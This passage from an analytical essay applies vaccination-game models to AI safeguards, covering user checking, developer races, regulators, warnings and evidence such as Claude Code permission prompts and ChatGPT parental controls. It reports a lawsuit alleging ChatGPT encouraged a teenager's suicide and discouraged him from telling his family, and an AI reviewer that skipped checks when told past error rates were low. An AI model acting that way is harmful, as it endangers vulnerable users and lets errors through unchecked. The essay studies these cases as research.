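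The formula from Bauch and Earn's game applies here if agents mix at random, the safeguard works perfectly and an agent can be compromised again after a clean-up. The infection risk is then the share of time an unprotected agent spends compromised. The earlier worked example also applies unchanged. If a warning led all owners to take free but only moderately effective precautions, fewer would adopt the safeguard and more agents could be compromised at any given time.

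Whether this would happen outside a model depends partly on who makes the choice. In the vaccination game each parent decides separately, but many owners of AI agents keep the default settings, so the supplier could protect or expose all of them at once by tightening or relaxing those defaults. The mechanism works only if many owners understand the risk, have a real choice and revisit that choice. Companies that run their own agents are more likely to meet these conditions than people using an assistant on a phone.

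### Few developers, and other people's losses

Developers' safeguards also differ from vaccines in that there are only a few leading developers. One leading developer's decision could change the overall risk from AI a great deal, whereas a single patient's decision has no noticeable effect on the size of an epidemic. That should reduce free-riding. Varian shows that, when safety depends on the total effort of identical members, voluntary effort stays the same as the group grows while the best level of effort rises. In the example above, two companies would ideally make two units of effort and three companies would make three, but self-interest produces one unit in both cases.

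A small number of firms can also watch each other and negotiate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking AI firms could slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. But unlike patients, these firms compete with each other. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories race faster when safety work becomes more effective, which cancels 26 to 34% of the safety gain. The laboratories are in a sense relaxing in response to lower risk, but they do so because of the prize for winning, not because they are free-riding on others' protection.

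Another difference is that a person who skips a vaccine risks their own health, while many of the harms from AI fall on people who neither built nor chose the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that companies may therefore have too little incentive to reduce these harms, and gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the victim's consent.

In the vaccination game, such a company is like a person who would hardly mind catching the disease. Its r is so high that self-interest gives it no reason to adopt the safeguard, even when the danger is greatest. Its uptake is therefore already zero, and a warning can't lower it. If the company has the safeguard anyway, it probably adopted it because of reputation, legal liability, customer demands or staff convictions, and publicity about harm is likely to strengthen these reasons. The epidemic mechanism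 is therefore weakest for safeguards that mainly protect third parties, which is also where the shortfall in protection may be largest.

### Harm that nobody can learn from

In epidemic models, people can learn from one season to the next, but a catastrophe that can happen only once gives them no such chance. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) treats such catastrophes as a separate problem. Before one happens, a world with good safeguards can look the same as a world with bad ones. The fifth condition is therefore not met, because it requires people to see the danger fall after a warning and then relax in response.

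Safeguards may not benefit from this. Developers who have never seen a catastrophe could see testing as nothing but a burden, like the parents in Bauch's 2005 model who see no disease. Useless precautions might also survive longer than they do in Zhang and colleagues' model. If a developer replaced serious testing with a reassuring but empty procedure, it might take a disaster to reveal the mistake. Near misses and smaller incidents could provide some of the missing evidence, but only if they have the same causes as the disaster people fear.

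Deliberate attacks complicate the evidence further because attackers, unlike diseases, can plan around safeguards. In Varian's model, if defence takes little effort relative to what the defender has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. An observer would see no attacks and might conclude that the defences were unnecessary, but the attacks would resume if the defender removed them.

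### Giving up AI altogether

People who hear about a chatbot's mistakes can stop using it, whereas people who hear about a disease can avoid crowds but can't easily leave the population in which it spreads. Quitting the chatbot protects people from its errors more fully than checking its answers does, but they lose whatever benefit they got from it.

It also makes figures on uptake hard to interpret. Suppose 300 of a chatbot's 1,000 users check its answers, and a warning leads 150 of them and 50 of the others to stop using the chatbot. Only 150 of the remaining 800 users check answers, so uptake has fallen from 30% to 19% although nobody has become less careful. A survey of current users would seem to confirm the epidemic result, even though uptake fell because the most cautious people left. To distinguish people becoming less careful from careful people leaving, a study would have to follow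 the same people over time, including those who quit.

Giving up AI protects people only against harm from their own use. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still lose money to a fraudster who uses one, or lose service when an AI agent breaks into a company they depend on. Non-users have to rely on safeguards that other people choose to prevent those harms, and have none of their own to drop.

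## What do game models of AI predict when risk is publicised?

Researchers have built games about AI in which users, developers, regulators and journalists pursue their own interests. Most of these games are used to study what makes developers build safe products, and few include warnings. The one most like the vaccination game, in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), concerns how often users check whether a product is safe. The paper defines trust as checking less often. A user who trusts a developer keeps using its product without spending resources on checking it.

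### When a check is worth its cost

The model is an evolutionary game in which users have five strategies. Each user deals with one developer for n rounds, and that developer's product is either safe or unsafe throughout. A safe product gives the user a benefit b in each round, while an unsafe one does harm h. Each check reduces the user's payoff by e.

The table gives a user's average payoff per round over ten rounds. Users in the last two rows check only a quarter of the time once three rounds in a row have had the same result.

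| User's strategy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the product, never check | b | −h |
| Never use the product | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | b − e | −h/10 − e |
| Check less after three safe rounds | b − 0.475e | −h/10 − e |
| Check less after three unsafe rounds | b − e | −h/10 − 0.475e |

Everyone who checks tries the product once and stops using it if it turns out to be unsafe, so they suffer the harm in only one round. Suppose a share q of developers is unsafe. A user who never checks then gets (1 − q)b − qh on average, and a user who checks every round gets (1 − q)b − qh/n − e. Checking every round is the better of the two when

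q > e/(h(1 − 1/n))

The paper does not state this threshold, but it follows from the payoffs. If e is 0.09, h is 2 and n is 10, checking avoids nine-tenths of the harm from an unsafe developer, which is worth 1.8 per round. Checking is therefore worthwhile once 5% of developers are unsafe (0.09/1.8). Users who relax after three safe rounds check less often, so once 2.4% of developers are unsafe, they do better than users who never check.

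Developers respond to how many users check. In the simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from each customer, safety costs 0.5, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty of 0.1 per round of use. A safe developer makes 3.5 from any customer. An unsafe one makes 3.9 from a customer who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that customer leaves after the first round. If everybody starts as a customer, safety is more profitable once about 11% of them check.

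Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI, and developers are unsafe | An unsafe product does its users net harm |
| Everybody uses unsafe AI | An unsafe product is still better than none, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everybody uses safe AI | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

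Nobody checks in any of the three. When everybody uses safe AI, the penalty keeps developers safe. When the penalty is too small to do that, as in the simulations, only users' checks give developers a reason to be safe, and the result depends on the cost of a check. The harm in these simulations was 0.8, so the threshold is e/0.72.

When checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, most users came to check and developers became safe. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5, which puts the threshold at 69%, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking because products were safe, developers cut safety, and more vigilant users became dominant again. When each check reduced the payoff by 1, the threshold was above 100%, so checking every round was never better than not checking. Most users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then stopped using the product.

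Even when checks are cheap, the good result may not last. Bashir and colleagues prove that a population in which everyone checks and every developer is safe is unstable, because anyone who stops checking saves the cost. When checks are very cheap, that saving is small, so checking may decline only slowly.

They also simulated users and developers who learn from their own experience instead of copying others, and who sometimes try a strategy at random. Safe behaviour persisted at higher checking costs in these runs. With a lot of random experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe when a check cost 2. Users who experiment still check sometimes, even when it hardly seems worthwhile.

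### Free-riding on other people's checks

In this model, one user's checks protect others, because a developer that loses enough customers to checking has reason to become safe. Checks would do little for other users if product quality were fixed. Once developers are safe, a user who never checks gets a safe product while others bear the burden of checking. Checking is therefore a strategic substitute, as vaccination is, meaning that people have less reason to do it when others do. The share of users whose checks keep developers safe, 11%, is a little like the herd immunity threshold. In both cases, successful protection makes people see less danger and stop checking or vaccinating, which weakens the protection.

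There is also a mixed state, similar to the equilibrium of the vaccination game, in which 11% of users check and just enough developers are unsafe to make checking worthwhile. Bashir and colleagues list this state but rule it out, saying the share of safe developers would exceed 100%. Their formula gives a share above 100% only if an unsafe product still benefits its users. If it harms them and checking is a small enough burden, the state exists. When users can only check every round or never check, behaviour cycles around this state without settling.

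The comparison with vaccination is limited because a vaccine prevents infection, while a check detects an unsafe product only after it has done harm once. A large enough penalty also makes developers act safely even if nobody checks, but there is no equivalent deterrent for a virus.

### Regulators and journalists

Several of the same researchers had found a similar cycle among regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users choosing whether to trust AI, developers choosing whether to follow safety rules, and regulators choosing whether to enforce them. In the basic version, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing, so they always do better by not enforcing.

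In the next version of the model, governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. With the values used, and if every user trusts AI, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce. Once developers comply, regulators have nobody to catch, so they enforce less and unsafe developers return.

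Publicity can break this cycle. In another version, users know each regulator's reputation and use AI only if the regulator does its job. Because regulators also gain when people use AI, for example through taxes on sales, they have a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer complies. If enforcement costs more than regulators gain from AI use, they neglect it, and users avoid even products that would have been worth using. Comparing the two versions suggests that a safeguard is less likely to undermine itself when the reward is for maintaining it rather than for finding dangers.

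Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, asked where users would get such information. They added commentators, such as journalists, who recommend for or against using a product. A commentator can pay to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or can save the money and sometimes be wrong. Correct recommendations improve a commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. Users either follow the advice or never use AI. Investigating pays when

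share of users who follow × chance of error without investigating × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

Suppose a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, and that a correct recommendation adds 1 to their payoff while a wrong one subtracts 1. If investigating subtracts 0.5, it is worthwhile when more than half of users follow the advice. If it subtracts 5, it isn't worthwhile even when all users follow the advice, unless the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong add up to more than 10. In the simulations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators had little reputation to gain or lose.

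When commentators do investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products and safety becomes profitable. With the paper's payoffs, only one commentator in eight needs to investigate for this to happen, if every user follows the advice and no regulator enforces the rules. Regulators then stop enforcing, because good reporting leaves few violations to catch. Reporting replaces regulation much as masks can replace vaccines. This does no harm while the reporting lasts, but safety comes to depend on the reporting. If commentators investigate regulators instead, enforcement remains necessary and continues unless it is very expensive.

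The condition for investigating does not depend on how many developers are unsafe, so commentators don't relax when products become safer. This follows from an assumption that may be unrealistic. A commentator who doesn't investigate has the same chance of being wrong however rare unsafe products are. But if 99% of products were safe, a lazy commentator could recommend them all and be wrong only 1% of the time. With that change, and with every user following the advice, investigating pays only if

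share of unsafe developers > cost of investigating/(gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

This has the same form as the threshold for checking. If the cost is 0.5, the gain is 4 and the loss is 1, commentators stop investigating when fewer than 10% of developers are unsafe. The cycle of vigilance and neglect could then affect reporting too.

Public information about harm can also make safer AI spread by itself. In Lewis-Sandy (2026), *The Two Genie Game*, users choose between an assistant that seeks their approval and one that tries to limit harm to everyone. The second is less convenient because it asks questions and sometimes refuses. The community keeps a lasting record of harm, which some users pay much more attention to than others. Under the model's assumptions, the safer assistant almost always takes over once enough people use it, but below that level people drift back to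 the other one. Adoption is a strategic complement in this model, meaning that each person's adoption makes adopting more attractive to others, so there is no free-riding. But people can become stuck with the supposedly safer assistant when its definition of harm doesn't match theirs.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and other members of the group (2025) tested some of these predictions by having GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024, play the roles in the game with regulators. The simulated players were less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts, and making trust depend on regulators' reputation sometimes led to worse results. The two models also behaved differently, so these runs are weak evidence about people.

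### Knowing who is ahead

Publicity may show developers how advanced a rival is as well as how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses the effect of knowing how advanced rivals are. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so going from full safety to none adds one point. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

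A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value of a rival's success depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
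|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever a rival is close behind, even if both are very capable, so knowing a rival's capability can increase the danger. The fourth row is an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the leader can slow down after learning that its rival is far behind, and this happens often enough to make the race safer.

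Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores. When decisiveness is low, a small lead hardly matters and neither state gains much by cutting safety. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds about 6, at which point a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that, openness is safer. They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and more decisive near the end.

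Two Cold War cases illustrate the theory, but they were chosen for that purpose and so don't test it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme without proving its claims. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles fast. In 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik was public proof of a real and narrow Soviet lead, and it also intensified competition.

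Secrecy also makes cooperation between firms harder, an effect that neither model includes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can agree to slow down only if each can respond when the other breaks the agreement. The longer a firm can hide new capabilities before releasing them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the harder the agreement is to sustain.

### Learning that the technology is dangerous

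Information about risk has a different effect. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) models self-improving AI as a simple game between two developers. Each gains 1 by going ahead, but doing so creates a risk for both. If the risks add up, each developer that goes ahead reduces both developers' payoffs by the same amount, and three cases are possible.

| Cost of the risk to each developer | What self-interested developers do | Result |
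|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both go ahead | Both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both go ahead | Both lose, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Above 1 | Neither goes ahead | No gain and no loss |

A warning that raises the believed harm from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore does not change what developers do, even though they now expect to make a loss. A warning that raises it to 1.5 stops them both. If one developer going ahead already creates the whole risk, then when the believed harm is above 1, each developer will hold back if it expects the other to do so, but if the other is going ahead anyway, it might as well take the benefit too. A more serious warning does not make a developer more willing to go ahead in either version.

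Larger models show similarly sudden changes. In the evolutionary race model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), developers who cut safety bear some of the risk themselves. Predicted unsafe play is 99.2% when this risk is low, 98.0% when it is medium and 1.9% when it is high. A study comparing behaviour after a mild and a moderate warning would find almost no difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that warnings don't matter.

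In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last choice and their position in the race as well as to the risk. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, so a warning could have less effect on a developer that is behind.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose at least as much safety when a disaster would do more harm on average, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. A warning that convinced both sides that a disaster would be worse should have the same effect. Convincing only one side would achieve less, because a state that cares more about disaster still cuts safety when its rival does. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, a rival's carelessness makes a state's own precautions less worthwhile too. Both effects are the reverse of free-riding, in which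 a state would cut safety because its rival was careful.

Real warnings often reveal a laboratory's progress as well as a danger, as when a laboratory reports that its model can help design a weapon. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it, and a rival that decides whether to bring forward its next research investment. In the model, more advanced laboratories withhold their evidence more often because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up. Subsidising reports can produce more warnings but also make each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce this reaction.

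Ding proves that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident if its only reason to publish them is to prevent a shared accident. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected its rival's reaction to outweigh the benefit of the warning. The proof does not cover a laboratory that publishes a warning to impress investors.

### Adding a warning to the checking model

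None of these models reproduces the vaccination result for AI, where warnings would lead people to take easier precautions instead of a more burdensome safeguard. Users in Balabanova and colleagues' model, and in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), can use or refuse a product but have no easier precaution available. Bashir and colleagues list the limited visibility of incidents among their omissions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) leaves the effect of highly publicised failures on developers' incentives to future research.

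The checking model can be extended to include a warning. The figures below are an illustration, not published results. They assume that users either check every round or never check, and that developers have the payoffs from the simulations. They use ten rounds, with e set to 0.09 and h to 2. The figures are long-run averages because behaviour in this version cycles around the mixed state.

| Effect of the warning on users | Users who check | Unsafe developers | Average harm per round to users who never check |
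|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 5% | 0.10 |
| They take free precautions that halve the harm | 11% | 10% | 0.10 |
| The harm seems twice as bad | 11% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Both of these | 11% | 5% | 0.05 |
| A check costs half as much | 11% | 2.5% | 0.05 |

The second row comes closest to the vaccination result. Precautions make an unsafe product less harmful, so fewer users check at first. Developers then gain from cutting safety, and the share of unsafe products rises until checking is worthwhile again. Users' average harm ends up unchanged, as it did with free masks in the epidemic example. The difference is that checking recovers, and the lasting fall is in developers' safety.

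Checking returns to 11% in every row because developers gain nothing at that level by switching between safe and unsafe products, and the warning did not change developers' payoffs. A late enough survey of how often users check could therefore give the same result for a warning that works well and one that backfires. Measuring the safety of the products would reveal the difference. This assumes that developers notice how many users check and adjust to it. Only data on real users' behaviour can show how often they check after a warning.

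Publicity can also change developers' payoffs, for example if regulators respond to an incident by raising fines. If the penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.3, only 6% of users need to check for safe and unsafe developers to do equally well, so checking falls although products are no less safe. Once the penalty exceeds the 0.5 that safety costs, developers do better by being safe even if nobody checks. Not every developer would face such pressure directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that when a chatbot misbehaves, the firm that deployed it loses reputation but the supplier of the underlying model does not. The deploying firm can make the model safer itself or pay the supplier to do so, so bad publicity affects the supplier only by changing what its customers will pay for.

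## Do AI users take up or drop safeguards after warnings and incidents?

A direct test would warn a random half of a product's users about a risk, then record whether they check its answers, tighten its settings or stop using it. To detect free-riding, it would also have to vary what people hear about other users' precautions, as Ibuka and colleagues did with vaccination. None of the studies below did this, so none measures free-riding. They cover parts of the process, such as whether warnings change people's trust and how people respond when a warning appears dozens of times a day.

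### Warnings that chatbots make mistakes

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning has more effect. Among the 500 American participants, 116 saw only that line. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of AI and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then clicked through the same five prewritten conversations about health and answered questions about their trust in AI.

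Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 among those who read the cards and 3.97 among those who saw only the standard line, a difference that could be chance.

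The cards also shifted preferences from chatbots towards ordinary web search, by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the standard line, both for medical questions and for help with living with an illness or impairment. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, for which people still preferred the chatbot. Taking medical questions elsewhere is a precaution, as in the epidemic models, and it could reduce checking because the questions people still ask chatbots matter less. Less checking would do little harm, since one user's checks barely protect anyone else.

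Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes within minutes of the warning and gave participants no chance to check an answer. Most other experiments also don't examine checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle false information from AI. All 18 examined whether people relied on it, but only six examined whether people tried to verify it.

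The review found that general warnings, which are among the easiest for a company to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. A warning tested by Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims that AI produced. More specific information seemed to work better. When Cabrera and colleagues described where an AI system tended to fail, people caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

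A warning can be even more specific and concern a single answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants saw an estimate of how uncertain the AI was about its answer as a whole. They reported searching the internet for 51% of its wrong answers and 40% of its correct ones. Neither participants who saw no estimate nor those who saw uncertainty marked word by word checked wrong answers significantly more often than correct ones. A good warning may therefore direct checking towards wrong answers without raising the total much, and the benefit would not show up in a study that recorded only the total.

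### Whether people notice that the risk has changed

In the epidemic models, people take fewer precautions because they see less disease. A chatbot's users may have no comparable signal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time with some participants, and for a wrong answer every time with others. The table shows how often it persuaded them.

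| | Chatbot with a record of being right | Chatbot with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback adjusted to the chatbot's record within a few conversations, but those who got none followed a chatbot that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right. (The gap in the bottom row is not evidence that they preferred the chatbot that was always wrong.) People who get no feedback would not change how much they check when a chatbot improves or gets worse.

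Reliance in this experiment also tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes, instead of growing with a good record. This fits poorly with the checking model of Bashir and colleagues, in which users check at first and relax after a run of safe results. A news report about chatbot errors might have the same effect as feedback, but Jones and colleagues varied people's own experience, not what they heard about other people's.

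One study, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), did vary the stated risk and record checking, but its subjects were AI systems. An AI model reviewed drafts written by AI. It was told that looking up one item would take 3 minutes and that missing an error would waste 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes). This is the same kind of threshold as in the checking model.

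The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, though it did not switch sharply at the threshold. At a stated rate of 5%, it made a full check 54% of the time. When 30% of drafts contained an error but the stated rate was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and errors got through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. Adding an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped. These results are not evidence about people, but running the same experiment with human users would show whether news of a lower risk makes them check less.

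### What users say about checking

Many people already know that AI makes mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least some of the time, but only 13% said they always do.

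Other surveys found much lower rates of checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users verified AI content, and another by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The gap is probably partly due to differences in the questions, since someone who checks occasionally could be counted either way. People may also overstate how careful they are. These surveys each measured behaviour only once, so they can't show whether a warning changed it.

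The survey responses are more useful for the reasons people give. Those who did not check told Kelley and colleagues that their tasks were unimportant, that the AI had usually been right, or that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the AI, which fits the checking model better than the behaviour of Jones's participants. Nobody quoted in the survey said that other users' checks made their own unnecessary. This doesn't quite rule out free-riding, and neither do the reasons people gave Lazić for declining a vaccine. If chatbots are accurate partly because other users complain about errors, someone who stops checking because the answers are good benefits from those complaints without knowing it.

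Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, also asked people to mark the phrases they liked in sample notices. People responded well to advice to verify the results and poorly to statements that AI makes mistakes. They may not act on the notices they like, but the preference makes sense for people who already know that AI makes mistakes.

### Permission prompts in a coding tool

The largest body of data on how users treat an actual safeguard comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it normally ran commands only after the user approved them. Each approval request is both a safeguard and a small warning, because it prompts the user to consider whether that command could do damage.

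Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what it was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

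Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to a computer).

Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, that also lets its agent work longer without stopping. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than at home. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% could be partly a selection effect, if people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. But the company's bias would have to be very large to change the finding that most people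 approved a command they should have refused.

Free-riding is a poor explanation for why testers became less careful as a session went on. A developer who reads carefully mostly protects their own computer and data, so others benefit little. Other people's behaviour also didn't change during a session in any way that could explain the decline.

Habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring, explains the decline much more naturally. Users still reviewed some of the agent's work, rejecting 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans come up less often than commands and affect the whole task, and people seem to have kept paying attention to them.

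Inconvenience explains why people bypass prompts before a session begins, when they haven't had time to tire of them. Bypassing them can be rational. Suppose, using invented figures, that reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds and always catches a dangerous command, which would otherwise waste 10 hours of work. Reading then saves time only if more than one command in 3,600 is dangerous. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands could reasonably conclude that the rate is lower than that. Such a user resembles the parents in Bauch's 2005 model who see no disease, but is reacting to their own experience rather than to protection provided by others. Anthropic's data can't distinguish this learning from fatigue.

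From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new sessions on its individual and team plans in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another default. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic removed the effort of reading prompts instead of trying to persuade users to read them more carefully, so one decision by the supplier replaced a very large number of decisions by users. A warning can reduce the use of a safeguard like this only if it leads people to turn the safeguard off in the settings.

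A privacy experiment had a similar result. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), people could remove personal details from the transcript of an interview they had just had with a chatbot. Those who received suggested edits from an AI left in far fewer details than those who had to find them unaided, although both groups felt similarly comfortable. The researchers attribute the difference to lower effort, not greater concern about privacy.

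### Parental controls after a death

In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that it had at times discouraged him from telling his family, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. About a month after the lawsuit, OpenAI gave parents a way to manage their children's accounts (Windows Central, *OpenAI introduces parental controls*).

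OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls that take effect when a parent or teenager accepts the other's invitation to link accounts. The teenager's account then filters more content, and the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and receive an alert if OpenAI sees signs of self-harm. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI will notify the parent.

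There appears to be no public figure for how many families have linked accounts, although a widely reported death followed by a new optional safeguard should make this a good case for before-and-after data. The closest surveys measure something else. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025, just as the controls came out. In it, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their child did, and about three in ten parents weren't sure. Roughly four in ten parents had never discussed chatbots with their child. Parents who don't know that their child uses ChatGPT have no reason to link accounts, even after alarming news.

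The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit whose research had support from Disney and TikTok, has more recent figures for devices in general. In spring 2026, it surveyed about 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia (FOSI, 2026). Among families with access to a smartphone, 49% had parental controls on it and 68% had at least one household rule about its use. These totals don't show whether families use rules, the easier precaution, as a substitute for controls. If the two were unrelated, about 33% of families would have both. A smaller overlap would suggest that rules replace controls, and a larger one that the same careful parents use both.

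An older figure from social media is far lower. According to Firstpost's *Worried about what your kids are using ChatGPT for?*, Meta said only 10% of parents had enabled parental controls on their children's Instagram accounts. Applying either number to chatbots would be a mistake, because one comes from families describing their phones, the other comes from a company describing a single app, and neither followed a publicised death linked to the product.

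The safeguard has since drawn warnings of its own. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents in more situations. In August it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with built-in safeguards (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI builds dedicated ChatGPT experience for teens with parental controls*). In October the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published tests of that version. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert, and the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* warns that the product could give parents "false confidence". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

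If the institute is right, some parents may have watched their children less closely because they were relying on alerts that would not come. Publicity about the failure could prompt those parents to watch more closely, but it also makes linking accounts look less worthwhile, much as reports of a vaccine's defects lower uptake in the models. Nobody seems to have measured either response.

### When a warning comes with a fix

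Some warnings come with a specific remedy, unlike a notice that AI can make mistakes. Suppose researchers using AI find a critical flaw in software that many websites run, and its maintainers publish a patch the same day. News of the flaw might lead some site owners to limit access until they install the patch.

Limiting access to a website would be a precaution, but it would not displace patching, the equivalent of vaccination here. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, people give up vaccination for precautions because these are less of a burden. Restricting visitors makes a website less useful for as long as the restriction lasts, whereas a patch is installed once. The owner therefore has a strong reason to patch the site and reopen it, and the precaution mainly gives the owner time to do so.

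Free-riding would be more likely later, if few attacks followed. Owners who had not yet patched could see that the feared wave of attacks had not come, perhaps because so many others had patched. Comparing the share of sites patched each day with the news of attacks would show whether patching slowed.

### People who stay away from AI

Some people respond to the risk by not using AI, or by keeping others away from it. The Youth AI Safety Institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. A respondent to the survey by Kelley and colleagues wrote, "My job relies on fact, therefore I have little use for AI." In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, some participants moved their medical questions to a search engine but kept using AI for other purposes.

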